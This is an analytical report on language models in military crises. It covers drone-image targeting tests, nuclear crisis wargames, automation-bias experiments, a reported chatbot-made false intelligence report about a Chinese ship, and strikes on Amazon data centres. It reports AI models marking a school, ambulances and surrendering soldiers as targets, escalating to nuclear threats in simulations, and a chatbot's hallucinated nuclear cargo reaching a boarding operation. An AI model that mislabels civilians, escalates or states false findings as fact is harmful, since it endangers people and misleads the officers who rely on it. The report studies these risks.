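In the crisis games, each model read a written account of events. In November 2026 Vals AI, an American company that evaluates models, published a test of an earlier step, in which a model marks what is military in a picture. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* describes a virtual battlefield in eastern Ukraine with about 200 camera views from three kinds of drone. The researchers, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov, tested 14 models and also used real drone footage and satellite images.

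When asked plainly to mark military targets in the drone scenes, Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one in 71% of its responses, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 78%, and GPT-6 Astra in 6%. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zekada korkutan sonuç! Sivilleri ve ambulansları askeri hedef olarak işaretledi*, these figures measure how willing the models were to mark targets, not how often they marked civilians.

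The models made serious mistakes. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Opus 5.5 drew boxes around ambulances, medical staff and 14 separate civilians in a single scene. Several models marked surrendering soldiers. These examples show that such errors occur, but not how often.

The results for the Iranian city of Minab come closer to measuring whether a model can tell civilian sites from military ones. Satellite photographs show a primary school and a military compound separated by a wall. American missiles reportedly hit the school on 28 February 2026 and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of its responses, twice the rate of any other company's model, while OpenAI's three models never marked it.

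A model can avoid marking a school either because it recognises the school or because it declines to mark anything. GPT-6 Astra rarely marked targets in the drone scenes, so its zero count for the school may partly reflect reluctance. A fairer comparison would take only the responses in which a model marked something and count how many included the school.

Albeu cites Bloomberg reports that outdated intelligence and overreliance on the Maven system contributed to the real strike. Vals used recent images, from 2024 and 2025, and Opus 5.5 still made its error.

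NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports Anthropic's reply that the test assessed image recognition, not Claude's competence or involvement in any real military operation. That is a fair limit on the finding. According to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*, Vals tested commercial models rather than versions supplied to armed forces, and did not ask them to decide on strikes, which they usually refused to do. But an officer could still act on a wrong label even if the model did not recommend a strike.

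Ordinary safety tests would probably miss this kind of error. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that existing tests cover general social risks but do not check whether a model follows the legal and ethical rules of military operations.

### What an opponent cannot see

Different models gave very different results in the same scenario. In Payne's scenario about defending an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat in a 16-turn game, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each result comes from a single game, but larger tests of foreign-policy questions also found differences between models. CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* tests what models recommend on topics such as alliances and cooperation. According to Elbaum and Panter, it compared seven models on 400 scenarios, and Llama 3.1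 8B Instruct chose escalation far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A foreign government that knows which company supplies a rival's army might try to learn how the army's model behaves by testing how the public version responds to a simulated crisis. Anyone with an account can do this, whereas outsiders cannot question a secret planning system. Using the same model for civilians and the military could reduce misperception in this way.

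The simulations suggest that a foreign analyst could not reliably learn what advice a rival's staff received by querying the same model. Shrivastava and colleagues got different advice from the same model with the same prompt, so the analyst's answer may not match the staff's. Elbaum and Panter more than halved a model's escalation score with a short instruction, and an army's instructions are normally secret. The military version may also be trained differently from the civilian one, which may be true of Claude Gov.

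A model's behavior can also change between versions. Vals found that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to satellite images, while Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. The researchers link Claude's change to a new document on how the model should behave, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and which they say lacks the earlier version's emphasis on peacefulness. But the two Claude models probably differ in other ways too, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

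An army at least knows when it installs a new model. Its opponent may not, and might continue to interpret the army's behaviour by what it learned about the old one. Bayes' rule shows what could go wrong. Suppose that a rival sees a 20% chance that a government plans to attack. It believes that the government would move troops to the border in 80% of cases if it planned an attack, and in 20% if it did not. When the troops move, the rival's estimate rises to 50%:

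P(attack planned | troops move) = (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 50%

Suppose that a new model has made the government's planners quicker to recommend such moves, so that a government with no plan to attack would move troops in 60% of cases. The correct estimate is now 0.16 / 0.64, or 25%, but a rival that does not know about the update still estimates 50%. If the rival would strike first whenever its estimate exceeded 40%, it would start a war that better information could have prevented.

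An update that makes the model advise more restraint causes the opposite error. If a government with no plan to attack would now move troops in only 5% of cases, the correct estimate of the chance of an attack once troops move is 80%, and a rival that still estimates 50% underestimates the danger. The numbers are invented, and the example applies only if officers follow the model's advice closely enough for an update to change what the army does.

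### Leaders and advisers

The usual objection to these games is that armed forces do not put language models in charge of countries. Payne himself writes that nobody proposes to let them make nuclear decisions. The models in his games also played characters. One leader's profile described him as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so a model might escalate because it was portraying him accurately.

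According to Elbaum and Panter's summary of the CSIS study, models were most aggressive when they answered as the United States or the United Kingdom, which is evidence that the assigned role affects their answers. The rates of nuclear use in Payne's games are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would advise a real president to use nuclear weapons.

Other findings depend less on the role the models play. The models in Shrivastava and colleagues' study were advisers, and their recommendations still varied from one answer to the next. CSIS also tested recommendations and found differences between models. Vals gave its models no country to lead, and Opus 5.5 still marked a school. The evidence for unstable advice and mistaken labels is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular rate of escalation.

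Payne's results on forecasting may also apply to advisers, because an intelligence analyst might well ask a model what an enemy will do next. But his models were predicting other language models, and the games cannot show whether a human government would be easier or harder to predict.

A model with good general knowledge of strategy can still wrongly predict what an opponent will do. Boyce (2026) describes an experiment at the US Army War College in which panels of military and civilian faculty gave ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.2 the college's final assessment. No examiner failed any of them. Yet in Payne's games, GPT-5.2 repeatedly predicted more restraint from its opponents than they showed. A fluent answer may make a wrong forecast harder for an officer to question.

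Human advisers also work in organisations, where colleagues can challenge them and superiors can seek another opinion. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) objects that companies' tests in static settings reveal little about how systems behave under time pressure in a military hierarchy. The crisis games have the same weakness, since even Payne's deadlines applied to a single model with no staff around it. Officers might catch a model's error, or they might pass it up the chain of command, as the Soviet commands did with the mistaken label on Flight 007.

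A more direct test would give the same model the same crisis twice, once as the leader and once as an adviser who must set out several options. If the model also favoured escalation as an adviser, the objection would be much weaker. None of these studies made that comparison. The crisis games also did not test how models summarise reports, a task in which a model could mislead a commander by leaving out one fact, even if it recommended nothing.

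## Experiments and surveys with people who use or face military AI

A language model's bad advice can affect a crisis only if someone acts on it. Researchers have measured how readily people do so, though often with a task much simpler than judging an intelligence report. Sharing models between civilians and armed forces also raises the question of how officials judge an opponent that uses AI. A small randomised wargame gives some evidence on that.

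### Following a machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An officer with this bias might act on a computer's false alarm, or miss an attack because the computer raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten test rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer.

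The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and whether it was correct. They also told some participants that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" and others that it was still being tested. Overall, participants changed their answers 23% of the time.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little knowledge of AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but not enough to see its limits. They scored each participant's background in AI from 0 to 1. Their statistical model predicts that people with the lowest score would change their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate score and 16% for those with the highest.

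The fall is less certain than the rise. The published coefficients give 16% only for a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9, where the same formula gives about 19%. Few people scored close to 0.9. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

Participants who changed their answers may have been right to do so, since about half of the advice was correct. During practice, they had identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly, little better than chance, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much people rely on AI than of how often they rely on it too much.

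Participants followed a human adviser more often than an AI when they believed the adviser was well tested, but followed the AI more often when they believed the adviser was still being tested. If officers react the same way, they may be less cautious when warned that a model is experimental than when given a similar warning about a new analyst.

### Cadets compared with civilians

Soldiers might rely on machines more than civilians do because they work under time pressure, or less because they train for decisions that can kill people. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

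The comparison used the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds with AI advice in which the advice was correct and people did not switch | 44.4% | 45.1% |

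The third row is the most useful for judging automation bias because it leaves out the rounds in which the AI was right. Its 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. Cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 60% lower than civilians'.

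Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain this, but acknowledge they cannot prove it, because they could randomly assign the advice but not who went to West Point. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, when fewer people had used chatbots. The cadets took it three years later. Cadets did pay more attention to the adviser's record, switching almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still undergoing testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

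The last row of the table is probably weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than Kahn and colleagues take it to be, because it seems to include people who had no reason to switch. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 702 civilians playing five easier rounds each would produce about 1,560 rounds with such advice. The researchers counted 1,592, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer.

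The same counting may understate the cadets' advantage. If the AI's wrong advice matched a participant's own wrong answer, it could not mislead that person further. This probably happened more often to the civilians, who made more mistakes in practice.

### From aircraft to intelligence reports

In these experiments, people could often check the advice within seconds. An officer who reads a model's summary of 200 intelligence reports may have to read the reports to check it, and may never notice what the summary left out. The aircraft experiments did not test that kind of error, because participants always gave an answer before receiving advice.

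The AI in the experiments was also wrong about half the time, far more often than any system an army would knowingly keep. People can become less careful when a system has a better record. Lyell and Coiera, whom Kahn and colleagues cite, found in a 2016 review that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

A more accurate model might therefore cause as many mistakes as a less accurate one. In an invented example, a model is wrong in 10% of its reports and officers accept one in ten of the wrong ones, so 1% of its reports mislead them. A better model is wrong in only 2% of its reports, but officers trust its record and accept half of the wrong ones, so 1% of its reports also mislead them. An army therefore cannot learn how often its officers will act on false information by testing the model alone.

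Explanations might help people decide when to trust a model. In *AI for Military Support*, Schneier (2026) quotes research in which explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led people to evaluate a system's recommendations more thoughtfully. But Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti, who found that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A language model can explain a false statement as fluently as a true one, so an army would need to test whether the model's explanations help officers find errors.

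Senior decision-makers may be harder to persuade. Those described by the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wanted to know why an AI system had made a recommendation before they trusted it, and they weighed its advice against that of the human experts in the room. A president's advisers can spend time on such questions. The false report on a Chinese ship in 2026 came from a much lower level, where an analyst reportedly used a chatbot.

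AI may also leave fewer people to ask questions. With Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000, according to Kahn and colleagues. Fewer colleagues would have a chance to notice a mistake, even if the smaller staff were just as careful. Military procedures can also tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. An experiment with people working alone would not detect either problem.

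### Experts and models in the same crisis

In other studies, people and models face the same crisis separately. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes a wargame in which 107 national-security experts responded to a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and compares their choices with those of language models simulating the players. Such comparisons can show whether a model would choose as experts do, but not whether experts would take its advice, because the models replace the players instead of advising them.

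*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from George Mason University's National Security Institute, reports a similar comparison, made in December 2023 during a simulated crisis in the Taiwan Strait. A human team acting as the US National Security Council was proactive and at times aggressive in trying to influence China, while the AI's recommendations were consistently more reactive and defensive.

The frequent nuclear threats in Payne's games might lead one to expect the opposite. Another human team might have behaved differently, so a single wargame cannot show that AI usually advises more caution than people do. But the contrast shows that a foreign government could infer little from knowing only that a rival's leaders were using AI, since the advice those leaders received might be more or less aggressive than before.

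People's expertise affects how they use a new technology. Schneider reports in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* that, in a cyber wargame Schneider and colleagues ran, players who knew little about nuclear strategy were more likely to use the cyber weapon and attack the enemy's nuclear arsenal. Players were told in the instructions that the weapon's effects were uncertain, but those who saw no other way out of the crisis disregarded this.

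Schneider expects young soldiers and inexperienced leaders to overestimate AI for similar reasons. The West Point results give some reason to doubt this about young soldiers, who did better than civilians of the same age. But the study included no experienced officers, so it cannot show whether soldiers become more or less careful during their careers. It also provides no evidence about political leaders, who may have no military training.

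### Judging an opponent that uses AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports an experiment from early 2023 with 29 people who had at least ten years' experience in national security. They played Green State, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. Purple's moves followed a script that became more violent over three rounds.

CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups. Both received the same account of the crisis and the military balance, but only one learned the extent of Purple's AI capabilities. The other group knew that Purple had AI systems but not how it used them in its decisions.

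In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military options. The two groups did not differ significantly in how forceful their choices were overall. But the informed group chose the mildest level of response ten times and the uninformed group four times. The uninformed players more often chose mid-level responses, apparently to test Purple's abilities and resolve. They also wanted more surveillance to find out what Purple's AI was doing, and some worried that Purple would respond by deploying forces.

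By the third round, Purple had attacked Green's early-warning radars, satellites and airfields with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones. The informed players answered with limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way out. The uninformed players chose a stronger conventional attack, arguing that a decisive response might stop the war from growing. This difference was statistically significant, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

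The result suggests that uncertainty about an opponent's AI can make people respond more forcefully once fighting has begun. This would matter for dual-use models, because outsiders can't easily tell how an army uses them. But the evidence is weak. The players discussed their decisions in groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced a whole room, and 29 players provide less evidence than 29 people deciding alone. CSIS also made at least six comparisons, and six independent comparisons would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one significant result even if AI knowledge made no difference.

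The lack of a difference in the first round is also inconclusive, though CSIS says it runs counter to the claim that AI creates a security dilemma. With 14 or 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences. For example, if 25% of one group and 75% of the other favoured a military response, a standard test would find the difference about 80% of the time. It would miss most smaller effects, including some that could be important in a real crisis.

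Players who knew about Purple's AI were wary of attacking the large data hubs that processed its information. These often stood beside energy and telecommunications infrastructure, and the players feared that civilian deaths would draw Purple further into the war. This is some evidence that mixing civilian and military functions could restrain an attacker, as Kroenig and Massa argued about weapons. But the players were choosing targets, and did not have to interpret an attack on their own data centres or decide whether an enemy had meant to hit the army or the civilian customers.

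The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* gives a similar view from experts. Its researchers worked with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist and used interviews, a closed workshop in Washington and scenario exercises. They concluded that escalation depends on what an attack hits, how much damage it does and how many people it kills, not on whether the attacker used AI. They also thought AI's speed and opacity leave more room for misperception. These are informed opinions about imagined attacks, and officials might react differently to a real one.

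Uncertainty about how AI is influencing an adversary could also slow decisions while policymakers try to work it out, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The CSIS players who knew less about Purple's AI sought more diplomatic contact in the first round, which fits this idea, but they chose the stronger attack in the third. Uncertainty may therefore encourage caution while there is still time to ask questions and the use of force once fighting has started, though a much larger experiment would have to confirm this.

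*Playing the Adversary* (National Security Institute, 2026) describes an Arctic wargame in which human players represented NATO allies and an AI system played Russia. The organisers wanted to evaluate the AI as an opponent, so the game did not measure how a government's use of AI affects people's judgement of that government. To measure that, they would have had to give players identical Russian moves and tell only some of them that AI had helped to choose those moves.

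### An experiment on shared systems

None of these studies varied whether the opponent's system was civilian, military or shared. The CSIS study came closest, but it varied how much players knew about a rival's AI, not who owned the system or who else used it. A suitable experiment would show officials the same incident and randomly vary only those two facts.

For example, participants might read that, during a border crisis, an AI system in a rival country entered the control network of one of their ports and stopped the cranes for two hours. Each participant would see one of four versions:

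| Owner of the AI system | Users |
|---|---|
| Private company | Civilians |
| Private company | Armed forces |
| Private company | Civilians and armed forces |
| Armed forces | Armed forces |

Comparing the first three versions would show the effect of changing the users while the owner stayed the same. Comparing the second and fourth would show the effect of changing the owner. With only a civilian, a military and a shared version, the researchers could not tell whether participants were reacting to the company's name or to the army's use of the system.

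Participants would then estimate how likely it was that the rival government had ordered the intrusion, and how likely it was that an attack would follow. They would also choose a response from a fixed list, ranging from asking for an explanation to bombing the data centre. Collecting the estimates separately from the choice would help show whether participants chose a harsher response because they held a different belief about the rival or because they were more willing to take risks.

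Army use may be a good reason for suspicion, so a difference between the groups would not by itself prove that anyone had misread the incident. To account for this, the researchers could tell every participant that governments had ordered 20% of earlier incidents involving systems like the one described. If the average estimate was then 22% in the civilian version and 45% in the shared one, the label would have raised estimates well above what the evidence supported. The researchers could also measure how much participants disagreed, since a shared system might divide officials who saw the same facts without changing their average estimate.

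Researchers would struggle to find enough officials. If 30% of people would choose a military response to the civilian version and 40% to the shared one, the researchers would need about 350 people for each version, or 1,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 30% and 50%, about 90 per version would be enough. Showing each official several unrelated incidents would provide more data, but participants might notice what was changing and adjust their answers.

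The participants should also come from more than one country. CSIS acknowledged that its games needed more players from outside the United States, and American officials' reactions cannot show how Chinese officers would interpret an American system. Horowitz and Kahn included 1,000 urban adults in China but tested how those people used AI advice, not how they judged a rival. Researchers could give officials in both countries the same incident to read, with the names of the two sides reversed. If each group excused its own side's shared system but saw the other side's as military, both governments could misread the same kind of event.

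## The false intelligence report on a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. The players in the CSIS wargame had worried about an opponent's AI, but here the false information came from the American side's own tools. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing unnamed sources.

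### From the manifest to the boarding party

The case began with intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and falsely concluded that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Military officials treated the report as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

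Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that an AI chatbot had helped produce it and had misidentified the cargo, so they stopped the operation.

The table shows how many sources CNN cited for each step. It draws on the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) and on a Romanian version of the story, Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*.

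| Step | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Intelligence on the manifest came from Hawaii | No number given |
| The analyst asked a chatbot about it | No number given |
| The chatbot combined open and secret sources | No number given |
| The chatbot misidentified the cargo | No number given; one source called the report "entirely false" |
| The analyst used AI again to format the report, and sent it out | No number given |
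| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel prepared to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| Officials checked the report and found the error | No number given |

The evidence is therefore strongest for the military preparations and weaker for the steps that involve AI. Those steps may rest on the same four people, but it is unclear whether all four or only one knew about the chatbot. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from a single source, who also called the report entirely false.

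### What is still unknown

CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying. NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* adds that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound. The cargo matters for judging the error because some industrial equipment has both civilian and nuclear uses, and a human specialist might also have misjudged it. If the chatbot instead invented an item that appeared nowhere in the intelligence, it made a kind of mistake that language models are known for. One of CNN's sources called the error a hallucination, the usual term for a false statement that a model presents as fact.

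The chatbot's answer is not public either. It may have been that the cargo was nuclear, or only that it might be. In the second case, the doubt would have been lost when the analyst had AI write up the finding.

CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it may have been GenAI.mil but that this is unclear. GenAI.mil seems unlikely if the rest of the account is right, because staff are not allowed to put secret material into it. A chatbot that could search secret signals intelligence would probably have run on a classified government network.

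The accounts differ on whether the chatbot combined the open and secret sources. Most say it did, but according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed it the mixture. In that version, the chatbot needed no access to secret databases and could even have been a public website, although pasting secrets into one would have been a serious security breach.

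The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports, without naming a source, that the ship continued its voyage. It is unclear whether the crew or the Chinese government noticed the American preparations at the time.

### Responses

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. According to NDTV, US Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, also did not immediately answer questions about the incident. This silence does not confirm or deny the story, and armed forces often decline to discuss intelligence. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) mentions a congressional inquiry, but the inquiry is about F-35 aircraft parts that ended up in Hong Kong.

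Chinese commentary appeared within two days. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted analysts who used the incident to argue for joint work on AI safety. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, said that AI's speed becomes a risk when it takes precedence over checking. The article was fairly mild, considering that American troops had reportedly been about to board a Chinese ship. It shows how one state-run outlet presented the incident, and Chinese officials may have reached different conclusions in private.

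### The authority of a standard format

Officers who receive an intelligence report usually cannot repeat the work behind it, so they judge it partly by its format. A report in the standard format used to take time and training to write, which gave readers some reason to think a trained analyst had examined the evidence. A language model can put any claim, true or false, into the same format in seconds. The Maritime Executive describes the report on the ship as formatted like any other, and the officials who stopped the operation learned of the chatbot only when they looked more closely.

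An invented example shows how reports become less reliable when analysts check fewer of them. Suppose analysts properly check 98% of the reports they send out, and a checked report is wrong 2% of the time and an unchecked one 20% of the time. About 2.4% of all reports are then wrong. If AI makes reports so easy to write that analysts check only 70% of them, the share of wrong reports rises to 7.4%. The reports look the same as before, so officers who judge them by past experience will trust them too much.

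The second use of AI probably did nothing to correct the first, because an analyst who asks a model to format a finding is not asking whether it is true. The rewriting may also have hidden where the claim came from. A reader of the finished report might have thought that the nuclear finding came straight from intercepted communications rather than from a chatbot's answer to a question. The Soviet label on the Korean airliner in 1983 misled its readers in a similar way.

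Working conditions may have made a check less likely. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI had put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Several sources thought that younger analysts were especially likely to trust the tools, though the West Point cadets' results in the aircraft experiment are a reason to be cautious about that opinion. Some research supports the broader worry about weak checking. Defense One (2026) cites a Wharton business school study which found that people who use language models spend less and less time examining the results.

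It is unclear whether the late check was routine. If officers always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the procedure worked, though only just in time. If someone happened to become suspicious, the outcome depended on luck. Either way, officers might never have rechecked a false report that led only to extra surveillance. One of CNN's sources said that hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, and the public would probably not hear of the less dramatic ones.

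### Agreement between agencies that use the same model

A commander who doubts a report can ask another agency for its view, but that second opinion is worth less if both agencies put the same question to the same model. A commentary summarised in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* warns that the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department, the military services and others will probably come to rely on the same underlying models. Many assessments could then agree because they share a source of error.

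Suppose three agencies assess a ship's cargo and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If all their errors come from a fault in a model they share, they are all wrong together in 10% of cases, a hundred times as often.

Real agencies would probably fall somewhere in between. Let s be the probability that a shared fault misleads all three, and q the probability that an agency errs by itself when the shared fault is absent. Then:

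P(all three wrong) = s + (1 − s) × q³

If s is 4%, q must be 6.25% to keep each agency's total error rate at 10%. All three are then wrong together in about 4% of cases. The shared fault causes less than half of each agency's errors, but it makes a unanimous error about 40 times as likely as if the agencies were independent.

Independent errors are also easier to notice, because agencies that go wrong separately will often give different wrong answers. If there are five equally likely ways to misidentify a cargo, three independent agencies that are all wrong will choose the same one only 1 time in 25. They would therefore agree on a false answer in 0.004% of all cases. A shared fault is likely to give all three the same wrong answer.

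These differences affect how much an officer should believe. Suppose that 1% of suspicious ships really carry nuclear components, and that an agency reports them for 90% of the ships that do and 10% of the ships that don't. If three independent agencies all report nuclear components:

P(nuclear | three reports) = (0.01 × 0.9³) / (0.01 × 0.9³ + 0.99 × 0.1³) = 0.00729 / 0.00828 ≈ 88%

If the three agencies have only passed on the same model's answer, their reports count as one:

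P(nuclear | one report) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 8%

Boarding parties would find nuclear components on only one ship in twelve, but an officer who mistook the shared answer for three separate findings would expect them on almost nine in ten.

The commentary also says that disagreement among advisers can be useful to a leader. In May 2011, President Obama's advisers gave different assessments of whether Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan, although they had seen much the same intelligence. In the commentary's hypothetical, an AI system merges their views into a single probability of 63.7%, which looks precise but hides the reasons they disagreed. If the advisers had all consulted the same model, they might not have disagreed at all.

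As far as anyone has reported, the ship incident is not an example of this mechanism. CNN described one analyst and one report, and no second agency that seemed to confirm it. Officials also told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and have no common standard for checking the output. Using different tools should make shared errors less common, but without a common standard, one office may check carefully and another hardly at all.

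Different tools can still run on the same model. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft was offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, and that Primer AI, a smaller supplier, listed military services and two unnamed intelligence agencies among its customers. These early offers and sales do not show how many agencies use the same model today.

It is also uncertain how often a shared model would mislead several agencies at once. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the same model gave different advice when asked the same question again, so two agencies might get different answers, and one of them might be right. Agencies can also share a mistake without using AI. Three careful analysts working independently but relying on the same false manifest could all be wrong about the cargo. A useful second opinion on the ship would therefore have needed different evidence as well as a different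 model.

### Whether the case concerns dual-use models

A former senior US official told CNN that "the internal tools are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick," according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. If that was true of this chatbot, the analyst was using a dual-use model, even if it had a government name. But the official was describing internal tools in general, so the remark does not show which tool the analyst used.

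Analysts also make mistakes like this without a chatbot. In 1993 the United States accused the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but an inspection found none. The strike on the Iranian school in February 2026 is a more recent example. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military used AI to choose targets in that war, but that investigators traced the strike to systems that did not exchange information and to people overlooking an analyst's note that the building was a school. A good search tool might have found the note, so keeping AI out of intelligence work would not always make mistakes less likely.

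A purpose-built tool could also have misidentified the cargo. But if it only flagged suspicious manifests, it would have produced a warning or a score, and the analyst would have had to write the report and explain the reasoning, which might have exposed the error. A general-purpose model could interpret the manifest, connect it with other intelligence and help write the report, so one person could go from a question to a finished product alone. The case is therefore better evidence about general-purpose models than about sharing models with civilians.

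Sharing models between civilians and the military may have contributed less directly, through habit. Several of CNN's sources said young analysts were used to these tools. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for years to write essays and plan holidays, mostly without harm, may bring the same trust to an intelligence database. This could happen even if the military version had different training and ran on a separate network. The experiments on automation bias have not tested whether trust carries over in this way, and this analyst's age and experience are unknown.

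### What a boarding might have led to

The Maritime Executive expected a boarding to cause a serious diplomatic incident, which seems a safer prediction than the one source's talk of war. A boarding alone would not have been a war, and the Americans might have searched the ship, found no nuclear components and let it go. If nobody had been hurt, China would have had days to choose a response, as the United States and Iran did after the shootdowns of the 1980s.

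The danger would have been greater if sailors had died or a Chinese warship had been close enough to intervene. Chinese leaders would then have had to work out why American troops had attacked a merchant ship over cargo it was not carrying. They could more easily have concluded that the United States had invented the nuclear cargo as a pretext for stopping trade with Iran than that a chatbot had made a mistake. If the American government had blamed a chatbot, they might not have believed the explanation.

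## The Iranian attacks on Amazon data centres in 2026

In March 2026, Iran attacked data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The attacks raise the possibility that a government will mistake an enemy's commercial computers for military ones. This is a different kind of error from the false report on the Chinese ship, which came from the American side's own software.

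### The strikes

The war began on 28 February with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by firing a barrage of drones and missiles at the Gulf states, and drones reached the data centres on 1 March, according to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*. AWS at first said only that "objects" had struck a site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and started a fire, 404 Media reported. On 2 March, in a statement reproduced in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026), AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain.

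The best-supported count is two direct hits in the UAE and a near miss in Bahrain, which Amazon stated publicly and Reuters still used in September. Fortune (2026) wrote that drones or missiles struck all three sites. An internal AWS document, which Business Insider obtained and Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* summarised, lists one direct hit, one indirect hit with a smaller fire, and network faults at a third site, all in the UAE. The document may classify one of the two direct hits differently.

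The intended target of the drone in Bahrain is less certain. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis by Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, leaves open whether the drone narrowly missed the data centre or was aimed at something else nearby. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the Bahrain site was a deliberate target. This is the most explicit Iranian claim about any of the sites, but the physical evidence of intent is weakest there.

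### Damage and repair

The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported outages (Abuwasel, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*, 2026). Amazon acknowledged that government bodies also relied on the affected services (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*, 2026). Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and was running again the next day.

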